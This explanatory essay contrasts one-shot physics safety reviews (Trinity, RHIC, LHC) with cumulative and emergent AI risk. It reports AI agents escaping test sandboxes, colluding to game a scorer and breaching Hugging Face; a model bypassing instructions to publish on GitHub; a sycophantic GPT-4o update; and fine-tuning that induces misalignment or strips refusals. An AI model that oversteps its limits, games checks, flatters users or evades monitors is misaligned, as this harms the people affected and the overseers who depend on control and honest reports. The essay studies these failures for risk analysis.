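# One-shot experiments versus cumulative and emergent risk from deployed AI

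## What did the Trinity and collider reviews have to decide?

In discussions of catastrophic risk, a one-shot experiment is a test that might cause a worldwide disaster, leaving nobody to learn from a bad result. The usual examples come from physics. In July 1945 the United States set off the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico, after some of its scientists had asked whether such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Half a century later, physicists faced a similar question about two particle colliders, machines that smash nuclei or smaller particles together at close to the speed of light. These were the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

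Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises fears of comparable size, but AI development involves many steps rather than one experiment. A company trains a model, tests it, deploys it, sells access to it, changes it and starts on the next one, while other people use and alter the model for years. Harm could come from any of these steps or emerge from many of them together. *Cumulative risk* is the probability that a catastrophe happens at least once over a series of decisions or a stated period. Does limiting the risk of each decision keep cumulative risk low? And does a single review before release suit a danger that develops afterwards? The answers depend partly on how closely AI resembles the physics cases, and the physicists had a narrower job than popular accounts suggest.

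### The ignition question

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of theoretical physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller warned that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among those present. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Teller worried that the bomb would heat the air so fast that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The energy released would heat more air and fuse more nitrogen, and the burning might spread without limit. The group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

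Bethe, who went on to lead the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, estimated that the probability was very low. Robert Oppenheimer still thought the matter serious enough to take a train to a lake in Michigan to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke date the trip to the summer of 1942. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates it to July 1943, which seems late because Teller had raised the question a year earlier. Compton reportedly would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of ignition. Nautilus reports that Bethe dismissed this figure, writing, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

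The best-known written argument is a classified Los Alamos report from 1946, the year after the test. In it, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast hot air would lose it. Burning can spread only if energy is produced faster than it is lost. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts, the energy of a highly energetic outcome, and that nuclei would react about as readily as their physical size allowed. For the losses, they counted the X-rays that hot electrons give off, which escape because air is transparent to them. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, although the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at its lowest. Reaching even that temperature would have required bombs far larger than any then under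 consideration.

The assurance in July 1945 was less firm than Bethe later made it sound. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates, so the scientists could not rule out ignition on experimental grounds. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the conclusions at the time of the test had rested on longer extrapolations. The 1946 report ends with a request for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bethe was right about the physics, though. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse even less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed.

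### The collider reviews

In 1999, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Frank Wilczek, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger from RHIC. Wilczek, a theorist, had published a comment calling one disaster scenario "not plausible", and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that this reassurance had set off a surge of press inquiries.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possible disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the matter around it. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread outward at the speed of light. Or it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They focused mostly on the strangelet, which is dangerous only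 if four conditions all hold: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to pose a risk, a collision can make such a lump, and the lump has a negative charge. They judged each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible argument for the last two.

They also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and the review estimates that roughly 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on its surface. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all three scenarios and saw no reason to delay the collider.

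Other physicists questioned the Moon argument. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, started from the hypothesis that strangelets made on the Moon would break up before they could do harm, in which case the Moon's survival would not be evidence of safety. They used the rate at which stars explode instead, and found RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt". But that argument also has a gap, since a strangelet might decay before reaching a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described possible flaws in both sets of bounds, but granted that these flaws did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues had already said they did not consider the cosmic-ray evidence central. So the assurance rested mainly on theory, with additional support from astronomy that held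 only under certain assumptions.

CERN's management commissioned two reviews of the LHC, one published in 2003 and an update in 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) examined the same fears, added magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles that might break up protons), and found "no basis for any conceivable threat". They estimated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth alone. The one real difficulty with this comparison was that anything a cosmic ray creates by hitting a body at rest flies off at high speed and might pass straight through the planet, whereas a collider can create the same object nearly at rest. They therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes and which visibly survive.

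*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a critical account of a safety case that kept changing: statements from 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken, a 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating, and a 2008 paper made a more elaborate argument. It also reports that John Ellis, the first-named author of the 2008 review, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the outcome had been a "foregone conclusion". Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division. None of this makes the LHC dangerous, as the account concedes. But even with well-understood physics and a fixed machine, physicists returned to the question more than once in a decade because their theories had changed.

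### What made the questions bounded

An *exposure* here is one occasion on which a given harm could occur, such as a collision, a flight or a query to a chatbot. The word can also mean the number of such occasions. The *hazard* is the chance of that harm per exposure.

| | Trinity | RHIC | LHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared mechanism | Runaway fusion of nitrogen in the air | Black hole, change of vacuum state, strangelet | The same, plus magnetic monopoles |
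| Who took up the question | The bomb project's own scientists | Four physicists, at the director's request | Two expert groups, at the management's request |
| Exposures | One explosion | About 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over ten years | About 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of two main detectors |
| Finding | Energy losses exceed gains | No reason to delay | No conceivable threat |

In each case, someone could name the physical process that would do the damage. Reviewers could therefore break the disaster into necessary conditions and examine them one at a time, as Jaffe and colleagues did with the strangelet. Showing that one of those conditions failed was enough to rule out that route to catastrophe.

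For each collider, a single organisation decided whether to go ahead. Brookhaven's director could convene the panel and wait for its answer before the collisions began, and CERN's management could do the same. No rival laboratory was about to run a copy of the machine with different settings, and no customer could modify the beam outside the laboratory.

Collider reviewers could estimate the total number of collisions before the first one took place. Ellis and colleagues expected about a billion proton collisions a second in each main detector, for about ten million seconds a year. The hazard was also the same each time, because earlier collisions change neither the gold nuclei used in later ones nor the laws of physics. Evidence from one part of a run, or from cosmic rays at comparable energies, is therefore relevant to the rest of the run.

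Finally, the operators could turn the machine off. This would be no help after a catastrophe had started, but the laboratory could stop adding exposures if early results looked wrong. Ellis and colleagues planned an early check of their strangelet argument, which assumed that a collision of heavy nuclei behaves like a furnace far too hot for strangelets to form. They noted that a thousand such collisions would be enough for a first test of that assumption, which was to be among the first analyses of the heavy-ion programme.

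### Where the contrast weakens

It would be easy to put physics on one side, with a single throw of the dice, and AI on the other, with a long series. The collider reviews do not fit that picture. Jaffe and colleagues stated their results as the probability of one dangerous event over the whole life of RHIC, which they obtained by multiplying the chance per collision by the number of collisions:

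lifetime risk ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ × hazard per collision

That is a cumulative risk. If each collision had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of causing a disaster, for instance, RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years would carry a total risk of two in a billion. The reviewers could also use cosmic rays to put an upper limit on the risk. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions of iron nuclei have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has destroyed the vacuum, so RHIC's lifetime risk of doing so is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For nuclei as heavy as gold, which are much rarer in cosmic rays, the limit rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still negligible. One review held in advance can cover so many collisions because the hazard per collision stays constant, so reviewers can multiply it by the number of collisions to get the total risk.

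They did not say how large a lifetime risk would be too large. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that the first version of the paper referred to "a comfortable margin of error", and that in the final version the four said they were not trying to set an acceptable limit.

Trinity was also not a simple one-shot experiment, because it began a series of explosions in which the bombs kept changing. The 1946 argument about how much air a bomb could heat applied to weapons of the size then being considered. Wiescher and Langanke describe how the fear of igniting the atmosphere returned as yields rose from Trinity's 20 kilotons (the explosive force of 20,000 tons of TNT) into the megatons, and as the military began to test under water, where matter is denser and holds more hydrogen. The calculated safety margin shrank with each change. The uncertainty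 was troubling enough that Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reaction rates directly, although security rules kept some of the experimenters from learning the purpose of the measurements. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 did not ignite the atmosphere.

Ignition was one of several dangers. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. By March 1947 their Los Alamos colleague Reines was studying cumulative contamination, and he framed his estimates in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) in numbers of atomic bombs. A review of a single shot could not have determined the total contamination, because that depends on how many bombs governments choose to set off. Teller had made a related point in his letter to Fermi, writing that the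 danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour rather than in physical nature.

Castle Bravo is the clearest example of what the first review left out. In March 1954 the United States tested this hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced about 15. (The mailing-list post *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref* (Clark, 2001) relays a forecast of 5.) Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The atmosphere did not ignite, so the 1946 conclusion held, but it did not protect the people downwind. They were harmed because the designers underestimated the power of a bomb whose design did not exist when Teller and his co-authors wrote.

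### The life of an AI model

The AI models behind today's chatbots are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer begins with a long *training run*, in which thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights step by step until the model predicts that data well. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and carry out tasks such as programming. The developer, or anyone else with access to the weights, can change how a finished model behaves by training it further, which is called *fine-tuning*.

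Testers then measure what the model can do and try to provoke it into doing harm. They usually start on intermediate versions, before training has ended. Around the same time, the company's staff may use the model for real work, such as writing software or running experiments. This is called *internal deployment*, and it often happens before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

*Release* means making the model available outside the company, and it takes two main forms. In a hosted service, customers send queries to a model whose weights stay on computers the company controls, so the company can still alter or withdraw it. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights, and the company cannot recall the copies.

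An AI product keeps changing after release. Developers replace versions, rewrite the standing instructions, adjust safeguards and connect the model to web browsers, payment systems or other programs. Customers build it into their own products, and users find uses that nobody tested. Meanwhile, the developer trains a successor, often using the current model to do so.

What counts as an exposure depends on the harm. It might be a query for a model that gives dangerous instructions to a criminal, an hour of internal use for one that misbehaves inside its developer's own network, or perhaps a year for a slow loss of human control over some institution. A company can count its queries as easily as CERN counts collisions. The hazard per query is much harder to estimate because it can change with each new version, each added tool and each user who learns a better trick, and AI Impacts notes that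 researchers have no agreed method for calculating the extinction risk.

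## When in an AI system's life does risk arise?

The total risk from a collider could grow only through more collisions, because every collision was equally dangerous. Risk from an AI system can grow in three ways. First, the number of exposures can grow. Even if a chatbot's chance of giving a dangerous answer stays the same, more queries bring more dangerous answers. Second, an update, a new tool or fine-tuning can change the system, which changes the hazard per exposure. Third, the world can change around a system that stays the same, as when people come to rely on a model more heavily or criminals learn what they can use it for.

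A company that sees complaints rising cannot tell from the number alone which kind of growth is responsible, and the remedies differ. Capping use limits exposures but does not fix a bad update. Retesting the model might catch a bad update, but the results will look the same as before if only the users have changed. Some of the risk also arises before anyone outside the company has used the model.

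### Before release

Safety policies at the large AI companies have focused on testing models before public release. In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that this approach suits ordinary products better than powerful AI. Carmakers crash-test a car before selling it because the main danger is to the people who will ride in it. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on its developer's computers, and a test just before release comes too late for these dangers. Thieves might steal the model's weights, or employees might secretly use it for their own ends. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, might also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. METR thought this could happen even during training.

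METR also considered training harder to reverse than deployment. A company can end the risk from using a model by shutting down a hosted service or stopping its staff from using the model, but the weights remain and someone may still steal them. Deleting the weights would remove that risk, but a company that has just paid for a training run has little reason to do so. METR therefore wanted companies to test models earlier, forecast the abilities of future ones, secure the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public more about unreleased models. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary.

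METR was arguing about what could happen, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published accounts of two cases in which models had caused trouble before release.

The milder case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involved an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model did things that the company's existing evaluations had not picked up. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest rules asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the barriers around it and published on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model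 evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions, and it wrote openly that it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. A release review that relied on the old tests would have missed these failures, which came to light during limited use under observation, while the damage was still small.

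The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was far more serious, and it began with a safety test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. It ran them with fewer protections than the versions its customers use, to see what they could do. The agents should have had no access to the internet or, in most cases, to one another. They got around both restrictions, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They were mainly looking for ways to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198.

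Measuring the danger could itself cause the harm, so the test was closer to the Trinity nuclear test than to a crash test. A review at release could not have helped, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

An earlier review might have helped. OpenAI traced the behaviour back to training runs in May and June, when agents began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. Unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over one of these runs. Staff noticed some of this in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. When a security team repaired an internal service in early July, the leaders of that response did not know how extensively agents had been using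 it to communicate, and the tests then resumed.

OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but nobody had switched on such monitoring for these tests. The company believes the current version of the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. It published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected the breach to its own agents. It had strengthened the safeguards on one internal use of its models but left another without them.

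### When the developer updates a released model

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after adding the model to ChatGPT. An update that it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could affect people's mental health or encourage risky behaviour.

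The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before launching it. Its automated tests generally looked good, though none measured sycophancy directly, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update based on the user results. Two days after the rollout ended, it could see that the launch was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

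The fault in GPT-4o arose with a later update, so a review at the original release could not have caught it. The people reviewing the update could have, and their own testers had given them a hint. OpenAI reviewed the update but drew the wrong conclusion, so requiring a new review for every change would not have been enough to prevent the error.

All three kinds of growth contributed to the risk in this case. The update changed the system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault in its default personality could quickly affect an enormous number of conversations. People had also changed how they used the product. OpenAI wrote afterwards that many had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. Flattery may do far more harm to someone deciding whether to end a marriage than to someone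 who wants a recipe, so this change in use would have raised the risk even if OpenAI had not updated the model.

### The same model with new tools and longer tasks

How dangerous a model is depends on both its weights and the software it runs in. This software, called a harness, passes the model instructions, connects it to tools and may check some of its actions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer systems while attempting the same kind of hacking task. It found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100, with no change to the weights, when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT.

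The comparison comes from the company itself, covers one type of task and may describe a favourable case. But with a difference that large, reviewers who test the public product learn little about how the same model behaves for a customer who reaches it through different software, with other instructions and fewer checks. Ordinary tools can matter too. In the July tests, agents had access to an internal service for installing software packages, and they used it to exchange messages.

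Longer tasks involve more actions, so there are more occasions for something to go wrong, and each action may also become more dangerous as the task goes on. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. In the July breach, the agents responsible for most of the activity used very large amounts of computation for reasoning, and some tried riskier strategies as they used more. Checking actions one at a time offers limited protection, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

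This is imperfect evidence of what happens when an unchanged model is given longer tasks, because OpenAI had trained the long-running model specifically for such work. Still, although reviewers can test the tools and task lengths that the developer plans to offer at release, they cannot test every combination that customers will assemble a year later.

### When other people fine-tune the model

People who train a model further can change it in ways that neither they nor the developer intended. In the best-known demonstration, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security weakness. The resulting model also behaved badly when asked about things unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), its answers included telling users to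 electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a quick way to get money and calling for the eradication of humanity.

Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. The effect depended on both the code and how it was presented. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material.

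Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested for it in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions and paired them with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because they are also harder to notice when checking the data.

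More realistic training produced less dramatic results. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious.

The later paper *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport. Outside those fields, the medicine model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sport model 27.3%, across 1,344 responses each.

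Domingues and colleagues explain why such figures are hard to compare. Most studies ask between a handful and about fifty questions, use another AI model to grade the answers, and count answers that score below a fixed limit as misaligned. Each of these choices changes the reported rate, and the grading can confuse malice with a loss of competence. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets on 3,202 items. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with harmless answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. The misalignment therefore does not seem to be an artefact of poor testing. However, models with nearly identical overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

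Someone can also cause the problem with data that looks innocent. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on number sequences generated by a misaligned model could cause misalignment, even after sequences containing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, were removed. A business that inspected such a dataset before using it would probably find nothing wrong.

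Reviewing the original model at release would not catch these faults, because later training creates them. A company that offers fine-tuning through a hosted service can at least test the altered model. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that anyone has altered it, but can test the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model as a determined attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately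 on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology training raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. Even so, the model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking training made little difference, and no model in the comparison could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, after which OpenAI released gpt-oss.

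Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might manage that many, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. The model stays the same across attempts, so the chance of success grows only because the attacker tries more times.

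The study has several limitations, most of which it acknowledges. It used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and it did not restore the hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. It also did not give rival open-weight models the same treatment, so it may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. The accidental misalignment that Betley and colleagues found was outside its scope. Its worst-case estimate reflects what one skilled team could do with 2025 methods, and future attackers can apply better methods to the same weights.

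### When nobody can recall the weights

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in a few days because the model ran on computers it controlled. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss, because publishing a safer version of an open-weight model does not stop people from using the old one. Wallace and colleagues refer to a "lack of meaningful post-release interventions" for such models. They note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open-weight models, modified to stop refusing dangerous requests.

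A release review therefore has to cover much more for an open-weight model. If reviewers misjudge a hosted model, the harm lasts until the company notices and responds, but if they misjudge an open-weight model, harm may come from any later use or modification, perhaps with tools that don't exist yet. Releasing the weights resembles a one-shot experiment in that nobody can undo it, although the harm may still come from many separate exposures over many years.

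An irreversible release can still be low-risk. OpenAI gave extra weight to *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, because it could not intervene after release. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues judged the additional risk to be small. But they warned that each release might be only slightly more capable than the one before, so every release could pass an assessment of marginal risk while the series as a whole reached a dangerous level. They therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

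A closed model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights, which is one reason METR emphasized security so heavily. Information can also spread without the weights. When OpenAI's long-running model published its contest entry against instructions, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. OpenAI lists six successive record submissions that cite the entry. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had incorporated the method into its own work. The method was a harmless way to train small models more efficiently, but a harmful discovery could spread just as quickly.

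### When many agents interact

A model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes miscoordination as a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, conflict as harmful competition between agents with different goals, and collusion as unwanted cooperation. Hammond and colleagues also identify seven factors that make such failures more likely, including differences in what agents know, feedback loops, and network effects that carry a small change through many connected systems. Another factor is that a group can develop abilities or goals that no single member had. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), safety tests on individual agents cannot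 predict these group effects.

The Hugging Face breach provides a detailed example. Two METR employees and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research examined messages and transcripts at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

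The collaboration began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours, and they soon started large projects to trick the test's automated scorer. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent an estimated 10% of all task assignments during its active periods. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

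The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and the agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They were trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers, but their effort was futile because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform that check.

OpenAI describes an agent that was preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, although it had written in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and it treated this as authorisation and continued. Someone testing the first agent alone might have seen it stop. Other agents read the message board and declined to join, so the group did not influence every member in the same way. Some agents also miscoordinated, interfering with one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

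METR acknowledges that its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. It also acknowledges that its data did not include every relevant message and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. These limits probably affect the explanations of why agents acted as they did more than the rough number involved. The incident is also weaker evidence about how agents from different companies would behave towards one another, because these agents all came from one developer and were working on the same set of tests.

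In July the agents shared discoveries and influenced one another's behaviour, so the hazard per agent changed as the group grew. Multiplying a single agent's test result by the number of agents would have underestimated the risk. If 1,200 agents acted independently, and each had the same very small chance of causing harm, the total risk would be about 1,200 times the risk from one.

Human institutions can increase risk in a similar way. An outside review of the model could not have revealed that the leaders of OpenAI's July response would fail to grasp what another team had seen in May. Over time, organisations might also come to depend so heavily on AI agents that people gradually lose control, even without a dramatic incident.

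### How risk can fall after release

A company can limit the growth of risk once a model is in use. It can reduce exposures by restricting or pausing access, or improve the system, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's standing instructions within days of the faulty update. The large effect of ChatGPT's harness on hacking behaviour suggests that developers can sometimes greatly reduce a hazard without training a new model.

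Fine-tuning can repair misalignment as well as cause it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on harmless examples. About 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment on their tests. This is encouraging for developers who discover the problem, but passing a test does not prove that the fault is gone. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which, after some treatments, models passed standard evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt contained particular cues.

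People can also make the world safer around an existing model. METR gives the example that people who know a model can produce convincing fake photographs can be appropriately suspicious of what they see. Software companies can fix the weaknesses that an AI system might exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, while testing the company's defences. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in its source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security weakness, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. The new version protects everyone who installs it, whether the attacker is a person, a hosted model or an open-weight model.

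Such improvements depend on people finding the problem and fixing it properly. The same report describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. For an open-weight model, even a verified fix protects only against users who choose to install it, so the most important defences are in the software and institutions that the model might be used to attack.

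## How do small risks add up over many decisions?

A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe may look small enough to accept for a single training run. A company that accepts it for a hundred training runs faces a nearly one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophe. The total also depends on what the decisions have in common and whether the risk is changing.

### The basic formula

It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. If the first decision has a probability p₁ of causing a catastrophe, the world gets through it with probability 1 − p₁. It gets through the second with probability 1 − p₂, and so on. If the outcome of one decision has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting through all n decisions is the product of these numbers. The cumulative risk is the remainder:

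cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If two independent decisions each have a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. Adding the two risks gives 2%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the rare case in which both go wrong.

| Risk of each decision | Number of decisions | Simple addition | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
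| 3 in a million | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 20 | 20% | 18% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 63% |

Adding up many small risks overstates the chance of at least one disaster by roughly half the square of the sum. A sum of 10% is about half a percentage point too high, and a sum of 20% about two points. Below 10% or so, addition is close enough for most purposes, since nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe precisely enough for the difference to matter. A sum above 100% can't be a probability, but it is still the expected number of disasters. That number is useful for plane crashes but not for an event that can happen only once, such as the end of the world.

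The first row uses the limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the Trinity test. AI Impacts traces this figure to the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton, and compares the limit to the chance of dying in a single skydiving jump. Someone who makes a thousand jumps has about a 0.3% chance of dying, which is fairly low but no longer negligible.

Adding up the individual risks never understates the total risk, even when the outcomes depend on one another, as long as each individual risk is correct. That condition did not hold in the Hugging Face breach, where testing one agent alone would have understated the risk it posed in the group.

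### When decisions share the same unknown

Suppose scientists plan to run a new process ten times. They are 99% sure it is harmless, but if they are wrong, each run has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The first run therefore carries a risk of 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. Putting 0.5% into the formula for all ten runs gives a total of about 4.9%.

The true total is about 1%. If the process is harmless, the scientists can repeat it as often as they like, so the total can never exceed the 1% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, ten trials will almost certainly cause a disaster. In general, when q is the chance that the process is dangerous and h is the hazard per trial if it is:

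cumulative risk = q × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ)

The mistake in the first calculation was using 0.5% for every trial. After one safe trial, the scientists should lower their estimate of the chance that the process is dangerous from 1% to about 0.5%, which makes the risk of the second trial about 0.25%. After a second safe trial, the risk of the third is about 0.13%. The original formula gives the right answer with these figures, because it works even for dependent outcomes as long as each p is the chance of disaster at that step given that no disaster has happened yet.

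The collider question is close to this case because the conditions that would make a strangelet dangerous are facts about nature that do not change between collisions. A physicist who is unsure about them has one doubt about the whole programme rather than a separate doubt about each collision.

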